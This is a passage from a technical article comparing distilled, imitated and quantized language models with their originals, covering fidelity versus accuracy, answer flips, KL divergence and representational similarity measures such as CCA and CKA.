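That asymmetry is a concern if the teacher has a harmful fault, and Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that students can reliably pick up specific faulty behaviour. But it doesn't mean distillation lowers accuracy overall. $C$ has little room to rise because two competent models already agree on most of the teacher's correct answers. Correct answers usually outnumber wrong ones, though, so a small rise in $C$ can outweigh a larger rise in $W$. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, a rise in $C$ from 95% to 96% increases accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while a rise in $W$ from 50% to 54% lowers it by at most 0.4 points.

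Copying can also harm the student when the teacher's top answers are right but its probabilities are poor. In *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training for Knowledge Distillation*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) saved a teacher every ten passes through the training data and distilled a student from each version. Beyond a certain point, training the teacher further made the students worse. If 70% of people would label an ambiguous photo "cat" and 30% "dog", an ideal teacher would give the labels those probabilities. A teacher trained for too long gives almost all the probability to the recorded label, so a student that copies it faithfully learns little more than that label.

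### Two studies from 2025 that seem to disagree

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found little connection between a language model's fidelity to its teacher and its performance. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation, and suggested revising the conclusions of Stanton and colleagues. The two studies measured rather different things:

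| | Ramesh and colleagues | Lanzillotta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the fidelity analysis | Language models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Image classifiers with the same architecture as their teachers |
| Tasks | Maths problems, commonsense questions, following instructions | Recognizing objects in photos |
| Main difference among students | Size, teacher and distillation method | Amount of training data |
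| Fidelity | Same final answer, or similar wording of the reasoning | Same top-1 answer |
| Correlation with performance or gain | Mostly weak and non-significant, sometimes negative | Strongly positive |

Ramesh and colleagues used BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, to compare the wording of the student's and teacher's reasoning. The score's rank correlation with performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 on six maths datasets and from −0.13 to 0.30 on five instruction datasets, and none of these values was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because a student can solve a problem in different words, or repeat the teacher's words with one wrong number.

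Agreement on final answers is closer to what Lanzillotta and colleagues measured. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between this agreement and performance on any of the eight commonsense datasets. On the maths datasets the correlation was always negative, and it was significant on MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37), although their list of findings describes the maths correlations as insignificant. These figures pool students of different sizes. Ramesh and colleagues report that larger students both gained less from distillation and agreed less with their teachers, so the pooled correlations can't isolate the effect of copying. It is also unclear whether "performance" here means accuracy or improvement, since they use both descriptions for the companion figures on student size.

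Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of students on the same fraction of the data, one with the teacher's outputs and one with true labels. On a tenth of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student reached 35% accuracy and the distilled one 61%. On the full dataset, they reached 74% and 77%. When students' accuracies range this widely, $C$ also varies widely, and it contributes equally to fidelity and accuracy. A student with 35% accuracy can't agree with a teacher of about 74% accuracy on more than roughly 61% of photos, so some of the correlation between fidelity and accuracy follows from arithmetic alone. The students in Stanton and colleagues' experiments were much closer in accuracy, so the teacher's mistakes mattered more.

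One result in the same study suggests the opposite. On CIFAR-10, a version of the task with ten categories, higher temperatures improved test accuracy but lowered agreement with the teacher on the training images. This is only suggestive, because the training settings for that dataset weren't tuned.

The two studies don't really conflict. A student with little data does better by becoming more like a good teacher, but this is little help in predicting which of several well-trained students is best. Despite the weak correlations among language models, the teacher's outputs do matter. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the maths accuracy of its 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 56% to 6%.

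Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the role of data by splitting a student's expected error into variance, which comes from the particular examples it was trained on, and bias, which remains however many examples it gets. Copying a teacher reduces variance, which dominates when data is scarce. With plenty of data, the teacher's errors become the main limit on the student's accuracy. In one test, the teacher had learned from a large general image collection and had only its last layer adapted to each new task. On 1,020 photos of flowers, distillation reached 41% accuracy and training on labels reached 36%. On 75,750 photos of food, training on labels reached 82% and distillation 75%, while the teacher was right only 71% of the time.

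### Copying ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning (further training) open models on its answers. They had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so the students learned from its text alone. Some projects claimed to have nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach by fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion parameters, mostly from Meta's LLaMA family, on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations from the web.

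Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on coding and general knowledge tests did not improve either.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the original LLaMA model also produced one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The imitation models' answers were also similar in length and had the same authoritative tone, and raters without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the human ratings.

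Narrow imitation worked much better. The same LLaMA model scored 27% after training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more data, and that building better base models was more promising. They noted that they had tried only fairly simple ways of collecting data.

Later results limit that conclusion. Ramesh and colleagues found that training on a teacher's text significantly improved students' average scores in maths and commonsense reasoning but not in following instructions. This is almost the opposite of learning style without substance. Their students were trained on the relevant kinds of task, as in the 2023 experiments on narrow imitation. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on material derived from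 a much stronger proprietary model's outputs improved its maths, science and coding results. Such training can therefore transfer problem-solving ability, at least to a capable base model.

A model that resembles a good reasoner can still get the answer wrong. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes models that learned to write out intermediate steps before answering questions about a given text. Correct steps led to a correct final answer on only 28% of the test problems, and incorrect steps didn't consistently lower accuracy. These newer experiments mainly concern reasoning, so they largely leave in place the 2023 finding that a student can't learn facts from its teacher's answers if the training questions never touch on them.

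## Does a compressed model that stays closer to the original perform better?

Compressed models that differ greatly from the original usually perform much worse. But people mostly choose between models that stay fairly close to the original, and among these, closeness has been a poor guide to which performs best. Many compressed models end up very close to the original because they start with its weights, whereas a distilled student has to learn its own.

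### How people choose a compressed copy

A language model's weights are usually 16-bit numbers, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulated a simple version that splits the weights into groups of, say, 128 and rounds each weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels between the group's smallest and largest weights. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so if a group's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. More elaborate methods give sensitive layers more bits, or adjust other weights to compensate for the rounding. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), quantization shrinks a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 GB to 17 GB.

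Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model, has hundreds of published compressed copies, and that users would need a lot of compute to run a full set of benchmarks on each. Measuring KL divergence takes much less. Users run the original on some text and save its next-token probabilities, then run each copy on the same text and average the divergence over the tokens. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) reports that this takes five to ten minutes for six copies. The guide to llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run compressed models, sorts copies by their average divergence, and *QDA* (2026) describes an automated search for better quantization recipes that scores every candidate the same way.

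Users also compare perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. A compressed copy that gave both tokens 1/4 also has a perplexity of 4, although its predictions changed at both positions. Dutta and colleagues warn that changes can cancel out like this across a whole text, so they recommend reporting KL divergence as well.

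*G$^2$PTQ* (2026) defends KL divergence as a proxy for overall degradation because it measures the shift from the original directly, while the loss of accuracy at 4 bits is often so small that benchmark noise obscures it. KL is also repeatable. In *QDA*, rebuilding a copy with different calibration data typically changed its KL by only 0.5–1.6%. But KL only measures distance from the original, and *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post comparing compressed copies, cautions that a closer copy isn't necessarily better.

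### Stable accuracy, changed answers

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips to measure changes that accuracy can hide. An answer flips when it goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, and including those on multiple-choice tests would have raised the totals by 20–40%.

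Gains and losses in correct answers nearly balance, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a changed wrong answer can easily land on another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more often. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

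Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression. At those rates, compression makes 30 right answers wrong and changes about 53 wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 become right, the model gains 21 right answers. Accuracy drops by only 0.9 percentage points, although 51 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

More recent and much larger tests show the same pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that chooses among fixed options, with a 4-bit copy on 31,275 questions. The copy got 436 questions wrong that the original got right, but only six fewer right overall, so it must have corrected about 430 of the original's errors. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 8-bit copies of three smaller models differed from the originals' by at most 0.018 percentage points over 307,900 decisions, while 948 to 1,240 answers flipped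 in each direction.

These flips matter for some uses even if accuracy is unchanged, such as when a company needs the same customer to get the same decision after an upgrade. Dutta and colleagues also looked for a loss of quality in free-form writing by having GPT-4 grade answers in 80 short conversations on a ten-point scale. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But two compressed copies of the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 0.3 points higher than their original, which they put down to noisy grading. Noise of that size would make some of the losses uncertain too. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not show up as worse performance.

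### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues separate the number of flips from their effect. On a benchmark with $N$ items, let the volume be the number of flips, and let $f$ be the share of flips in which the copy is right and the original wrong. The copy gains $\text{volume}\times f$ items and loses $\text{volume}\times(1-f)$, so

$$\text{score} = \text{reference score} + \frac{\text{volume}\times(2f-1)}{N}.$$

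This is an exact identity wherever the score is the share of items passed. *HiFA4* (2026) gives it as helps minus hurts, divided by $N$.

If the original passes 120 of the 200 items on a benchmark, a copy with 10 flips and $f=0.2$ gains two items, loses eight, and passes 114. A copy with 30 flips and $f=0.6$ gains 18, loses 12, and passes 126. The second copy has three times as many flips but scores 63%, compared with 57% for the first and 60% for the original, so ranking the copies by closeness to the original would put the worse one first.

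KL divergence from the original model can predict a compressed model's score only if it predicts both how many answers flip between right and wrong and how many flip each way. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU. This is strong evidence that KL divergence tracks the number of flips, but not that it predicts whether they raise or lower the score.

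A badly damaged copy will predictably score lower than a good original. Suppose the original passes 70% of items and the broken copy passes a random 10%. The copy loses 63% of the items and gains 3%, so $f$ is about 0.05. A good model has much more to lose than to gain, so a large enough disturbance almost always lowers its score.

### Sixty-nine copies of two models

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. They measured each copy's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text and averaged its scores on benchmarks for coding, maths, following instructions and using software tools. They called the region near the original the "silent zone" and set its boundary at a KL divergence of 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral.

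| Rank correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all copies | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Average score, copies beyond the boundary | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Average score, copies near the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Volume of flips, copies near the original | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Share of flips that are improvements, copies near the original | −0.14 | −0.41 |

A negative correlation between KL divergence and score means that copies closer to the original do better. The correlation is strong overall, but mainly because of copies that have lost a lot of quality. Among copies close to the original, KL still tracks how many answers flip, especially for Qwen, but Nikolić and colleagues found no significant relation between KL and either the average score or the direction of the flips.

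For example, the two Qwen copies with the lowest KL, 0.0082 and 0.0083, scored 72.4% and 71.8%. A third copy had about four times their KL and was roughly a third smaller, yet it scored 72.6%.

The result was similar for 14 variants of the measure, including median KL, perplexity, agreement on the top token, longer passages of text, and KL measured only on the model's responses to instructions. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) found something similar when comparing quantization methods. One method matched or beat the perplexity of every rival that could run directly on the hardware, but it did not lead on every benchmark, and the rankings depended on the task.

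Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether KL predicts success on individual coding problems. They paired one Qwen copy with each of five others and looked at the problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42–49% of the time, which is below chance. This test is limited because the same copy appears in every pair and has a higher average KL than all five partners. Choosing the lower KL probably meant choosing the partner most of the time, so the poor result may mainly show that this one copy was good at coding.

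### How firm is the result?

The main result, a weak correlation between KL and score near the original, is partly circular because Nikolić and colleagues defined that zone as one where the correlation was not statistically significant. In an appendix, they used a different cut-off, keeping every copy that retained at least 99% of the original's average score. The correlations were still weak, at −0.07 for 18 Qwen copies and −0.23 for 22 Devstral copies.

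That cut-off has a different problem, because it selects copies by the score that KL is supposed to predict. Removing the low scorers weakens a correlation even if the underlying relation is real. When Nikolić and colleagues also included copies that had lost up to 2.5% of the original's score, the correlations strengthened to −0.55 and −0.47, and both were significant. There is no sharp boundary beyond which KL becomes useful.

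The samples are also small. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlation run from −0.53 to 0.54 for the 17 Qwen copies near the original, and from −0.63 to 0.33 for the 16 Devstral copies. Both intervals include −0.5, which would be a moderately useful correlation.

A narrow range of KL also leaves little difference in score to detect. The average Qwen score falls by 7 percentage points between the closest copy and the most distant one. At that average rate, the copies near the original would differ by only about 1.3 points, which other differences could easily hide. For example, two Devstral copies with the same format, size and KL (0.0027) scored 71.1% and 69.7%. If much of that 1.4-point gap is benchmark noise, no measure could reliably predict the order of the closest copies' scores.

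By contrast, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL increased across seven models, even close to the original. They used this to estimate, from a single benchmark measurement, how far a model could be compressed. The two findings can both be true, because accuracy can fall gently with KL on average while many pairs remain in which the model closer to the original scores worse. Helcig and colleagues also report that the accuracy of uncompressed models varies by about 1% between runs when words are sampled at random, as in normal use. By their criteria, some models stayed within this variation at as little as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed 5–6 bits for their output probabilities to be practically indistinguishable from the original's.

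Nikolić and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the question. All four work with ByteShape, a company that published 10 of the 28 Qwen copies and 8 of the 41 Devstral copies. A ByteShape copy with a fairly high KL has the highest Qwen score, 73.1%, so the company benefits if customers stop ranking copies by KL. Removing the two ByteShape copies near the original changes the Qwen correlation from 0.00 to about −0.28, which is still not significant with 15 copies. The Devstral figure of −0.24 isn't affected, because none of the Devstral copies near the original came from ByteShape.

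The average score also combines tasks that behave differently. For Qwen copies near the original, the correlation was 0.20 on HumanEval, a coding test, but −0.51 on maths problems shown as images when the model reasoned before answering. Closeness may therefore help in choosing a copy for some tasks. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that small deviations can accumulate over a chain of mathematical steps, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding problem. That explanation is tentative because there are so many correlations and so few copies.

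The evidence supports using KL to reject damaged copies, then using benchmarks on the intended task to choose among the rest, as Nikolić and colleagues also recommend.

### From divergence to changed tokens

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how many decisions a given divergence changes in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. A decision here is the model's most probable next token, so it can change without affecting whether an answer is correct.

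Within one model and one text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL, because a small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ shifts the gap between the two most likely tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$ but raises KL in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only roughly halves the number of changed tokens. Compared with ordinary quantization, one family of models trained to tolerate quantization had 29–57% of the KL but 55–77% of the changed tokens.

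The relation between KL and the number of changed tokens differs between texts because people average KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text a tenth of the tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01, but the average of the per-token square roots is 0.1 in the first and about 0.03 in the second, so the second should have about a third as many changed tokens. Maths solutions resemble the second text because the model is nearly certain of most tokens.

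Felicio found that total variation avoids this problem. For each token it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities,

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |P(o)-Q(o)|.$$

The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and the ratio lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. Felicio then compared pairs of copies whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL ranked 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order when the model and text were the same. Across different models and texts, it ranked 10.8% in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. In a later test on new models, total variation matched the share of changed tokens less closely, and the typical ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on code.

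Neither measure shows how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at the same KL of 0.10 on maths problems and with nearly the same share of changed tokens. Deleting the weights with the smallest values lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda, a method that also considers the activations each weight acts on, raised it by 4.8 points. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of boundary, and the gap is too large to dismiss as ordinary benchmark noise.

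### Errors in measuring small differences

Some of the difference between a copy and its original is not caused by compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted servers with identical settings and found that up to 22 of 2,400 answers changed. Compression to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 answers and compression to 4 bits changed 84 to 139, so this noise matters mainly for 8-bit copies. *Chinese Decision* includes a similar check on 1,200 decisions. Changing only the software that ran the model changed as many answers as changing only the precision.

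Rounding errors can also distort the computed KL divergence. If the original gives two outcomes probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the copy gives them 50.1% and 49.9%, the two terms in the formula are about −0.000999 and 0.001001, and the divergence is their sum, 0.000002. A rounding error of 0.1% in one term would change the result by half. Rounding can even make the computed divergence negative, which is impossible for the true value.

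Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured these errors in PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. They compared two 8-bit copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original in 16-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's usual KL function understated the average divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. With one common setting for averaging, it returned exactly zero for both copies.

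Yang and colleagues also quantized one layer at a time to find the most sensitive layers, and PyTorch's function put 19 of 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. The practical effect was limited, because the most common configuration still selected the right layers to protect. Computing the divergence directly from the logits with a more stable formula solved the problem. Repairing the function alone did not, because the software had already rounded the probabilities it took as inputs.

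Nikolić and colleagues computed KL with llama.cpp instead of PyTorch, so these errors can't explain the weak correlations they found. But llama.cpp introduces a smaller error, because it rounds the original model's logits to 16 bits when it saves them. As a result, even an unchanged 16-bit model shows a slight divergence from itself.

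## How are internal representations compared?

Flips and KL divergence compare outputs. Hidden neurons are harder to compare because they have no natural counterparts in another network, and attempts to pair them usually fail. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) trained two small networks with the same architecture on the same simple task, starting from different random weights. The most active neurons in one network responded quite differently from those in the other. But when weighted mixtures of neurons were compared instead of single neurons, the main patterns in the two layers were almost the same, apart from their sign. The networks had learned much the same thing but spread it over their neurons differently.

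A network can mix a layer's neurons linearly without changing its outputs. If a layer with activations $R$ feeds into weights $W$, the next layer receives $RW$. If $R$ is replaced with $RA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, the next layer still receives $RW$.

### Choosing which differences to ignore

A measure for hidden layers has to ignore some of these changes, and Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual choices in a hierarchy. The narrowest measures ignore only the order of the neurons. Broader ones ignore all rotations and reflections, which include reorderings and preserve every distance and angle between inputs. Still broader ones ignore every invertible linear change, which also allows stretching.

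Stretching a layer's activations along one direction can change which inputs are close together. Suppose three inputs have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is the second. If the first neuron's activations become ten times larger, the first input's nearest neighbour becomes the third. The next layer could undo this by dividing its weights for that neuron by ten, so the stretch doesn't change what the network can compute next.

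A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the bank from the fraud example compares two models on four letters, using a layer with two neurons in each:

| Letter | Language | Fraud? | Long? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | yes | yes | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | English | no | no | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| 3 | French | yes | no | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
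| 4 | French | no | yes | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The first neuron tracks language in both models and has a variance of 100. The second has a variance of 1 and tracks fraud in model A but length in model B. Fraud and length are uncorrelated across these letters. Every neuron's average is zero, so the representations are already centred, as most of the measures require.

### Canonical correlation analysis

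Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each representation such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,w'}\ \mathrm{corr}(Rw,\;R'w').$$

CCA then finds the next best pair of sums, which must be uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has one correlation for each of the $D$ neurons in the narrower layer. The usual score is their average, $\frac{1}{D}\sum_i\rho_i$, though some researchers average the squares. In the bank's example, the first pair is language in both models, with a correlation of 1. The second pair is fraud in model A and length in model B, with a correlation of 0, so mean CCA is 0.5.

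CCA is unaffected by invertible linear changes, so a direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with huge variance. Raghu and colleagues considered many of the low-variance directions to be noise. Their variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to explain 99% of the variance and applies CCA to those. In one layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions chosen with SVCCA were enough to preserve nearly all of the network's accuracy. In the bank's example, language alone explains 100/101 (99.01%) of the variance, so SVCCA discards fraud and length and gives the two models a perfect score of 1.

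Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives them different weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, observed that many directions kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, so they suspected that a plain average underestimates what two networks share. PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the original activations it accounts for:

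$$\text{PWCCA}=\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto\sum_j|\langle h_i,z_j\rangle|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum in the first representation, scaled to unit length, and $z_j$ is the list of neuron $j$'s activations. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. In artificial data with a known shared part, PWCCA stayed fairly steady as the unshared part grew, while the plain average fell. In the bank's example, the weights are 10/11 and 1/11, so the score is 0.91. The weights come from only one representation, so swapping the two can change the score.

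### Rotating one representation onto the other

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It measures what remains after the best one:

$$d(R,R')=\min_{Q}\|RQ-R'\|_F=\sqrt{\|R\|_F^2+\|R'\|_F^2-2\,\|R^\top R'\|_*}.$$

$Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular value decomposition $R^\top R'=U\Sigma V^\top$ gives both the singular values and the best $Q$, which is $UV^\top$. If one layer is narrower, researchers can add columns of zeros to its matrix.

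The distance depends on the overall size of the activations, so researchers often scale both representations to the same size first. This gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{\|R^\top R'\|_*}{\|R\|_F\,\|R'\|_F}.$$

In the bank's example, the covariance between the two language neurons is 100 and all other covariances between the models are 0. Each model's total variance is 101, so the similarity is 100/101, or 0.990.

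Linear regression is a looser way to align representations. It predicts each neuron in one representation from all the neurons in the other, and the score is the share of variance explained. For the two models, this score is also 100/101. Regression scores generally depend on the direction of prediction, because a representation with many extra features may predict a simpler one well while the simpler one predicts it poorly.

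### Comparing relations between inputs

Another approach avoids alignment altogether. Researchers work out how each network relates every input to every other input, and then compare these relations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their lists of dissimilarities between pairs of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, each list has 499,500 entries. Kriegeskorte and colleagues based the dissimilarities on correlations between activation patterns and compared the lists by rank correlation, but other researchers use other combinations of dissimilarity measure and comparison method.

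The combination can matter a great deal. The pairwise squared distances between the four letters are 4, 400, 404, 404, 400 and 4 in model A, and 4, 404, 400, 400, 404 and 4 in model B. The lists differ only in that 400 and 404 are swapped. Their ordinary correlation is 0.9998, because the gap between 400 and 404 is tiny compared with the gap between 4 and 400. Their rank correlation is only 0.5, because ranking makes the two gaps equal.

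Linear CKA uses dot products instead of distances. Let $K=RR^\top$ be the table of dot products between inputs in one centred representation, and $K'$ the same table for the other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^{\,2}}}=\frac{\|R^\top R'\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F}.$$

The first form compares the two tables entry by entry. The second compares neurons. Its numerator sums the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, apart from a constant factor that cancels. For the bank's models, linear CKA is 0.9999. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a nonlinear kernel that gives small distances more influence.

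The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores everything except which inputs are closest. For each input $i$, let $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}'_k(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the two representations. The score is their average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_k(i)\cap\mathcal{N}'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

In the bank's example, each letter's nearest neighbour is the other letter in the same language, so the score is 1 for $k=1$. For $k=2$ it drops to 0.5, because the closer letter in the other language differs between the models. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides the overlap by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets. If five of ten neighbours match, this variant gives 5/15, or 0.33, instead of 0.5, so the two scores aren't comparable. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which applies the CKA formula only to pairs of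 inputs that are near neighbours in both representations.

The measures differ in which changes to a representation leave the score the same:

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Same rescaling of all neurons | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | same | same | same |
| SVCCA | same | same | can differ |
| PWCCA | can differ | same | can differ |
| Procrustes distance | same | differs unless normalized | can differ |
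| RSA | depends on the dissimilarity | usually same | can differ |
| Linear CKA | same | same | can differ |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (by angle) | same | same | can differ |

### Why the scores for one pair differ so much

The bank's two models score 0.9999, 0.990 or 0.5, depending on whether one uses linear CKA, normalized Procrustes similarity or mean CCA. All three find a perfect match in one direction and no match in the other, but they weight the two directions differently. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write CKA as

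$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^{\,2}}}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along one of the first representation's principal directions, and $u_i$ is the vector of the inputs' positions along that direction, scaled to unit length. The overlap $\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2$ is 1 if the inputs have the same order and relative spacing along both directions, and 0 if their positions along the two are uncorrelated.

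For the bank's models, the language directions contribute $100\times100\times1$ to the numerator, and fraud and length contribute $1\times1\times0$. The denominator is $100^2+1^2$, so CKA is 10,000/10,001. Because the formula multiplies the variances of matching directions, language counts 10,000 times as much as the other direction, although its variance is only 100 times as large. Procrustes similarity uses the variances without squaring them, so language counts 100 times as much. CCA does not use the variances, so both directions count equally.

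Changing the variances in the example shows how each score responds:

| Variance of the shared direction | Variance of the unrelated directions | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

Two networks can have a CKA of 0.99 because their representations are similar in nearly every direction, or because they share one dominant direction and nothing else. Mean CCA has the opposite weakness, because it gives a shared direction the same weight whether it explains the most variance in the representation or the least.

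Both scores also depend on how many neurons researchers record. Kang and colleagues showed that CCA and CKA underestimate similarity when the sample of neurons is small, as in most brain experiments. A small sample gives poor estimates of the whole population's principal directions, which reduces the overlaps in the formula.

### The case for CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made CKA popular for comparing neural networks. They argued that a measure should ignore rotations and overall scale but not every invertible linear change.

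Their first argument is a theorem about measures that are unaffected by invertible linear transformations. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activation patterns are linearly independent, such a measure can't distinguish one representation from another. Two unrelated networks then get the same score as a network compared with itself. When the numbers of neurons and inputs are equal, $R$ and $R'$ are square and invertible, so the matrix $A=R^{-1}R'$ gives $RA=R'$. With more neurons than inputs, one can add rows to make both matrices square and invertible, then do the same.

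Layers in image networks often have more neurons than there are inputs to compare them on. A layer with 16 values at each point of a 32-by-32 grid has 16,384 neurons, while the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Adding inputs solves the problem, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers have more neurons than there are images in the whole training set.

They also argued that the variance along each direction of a representation carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, so stretching a representation along some directions changes how later training proceeds, even if the network's current outputs stay the same. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores stretching can't detect this similarity.

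Raghu and colleagues had preferred to ignore linear changes because the next layer can undo them. CCA suits the question of what a linear layer could extract from a representation, at least when there are many inputs, while CKA suits the question of whether two networks arrange inputs in broadly the same way.

Kornblith and colleagues then tested the measures on a problem with a plausible right answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. Random guessing among the nine layers compared would be right about 11% of the time.

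CKA's advantage was much less clear in Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten small translation models, recording activations at four points within each sublayer. All the measures did better than guessing, but linear CKA was often not the best. At the last recording point, linear CKA matched 73.6% of sublayers correctly, compared with 95.2% for the version of CCA that averages squared correlations. The theorem did not limit CCA here, because the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has neurons.

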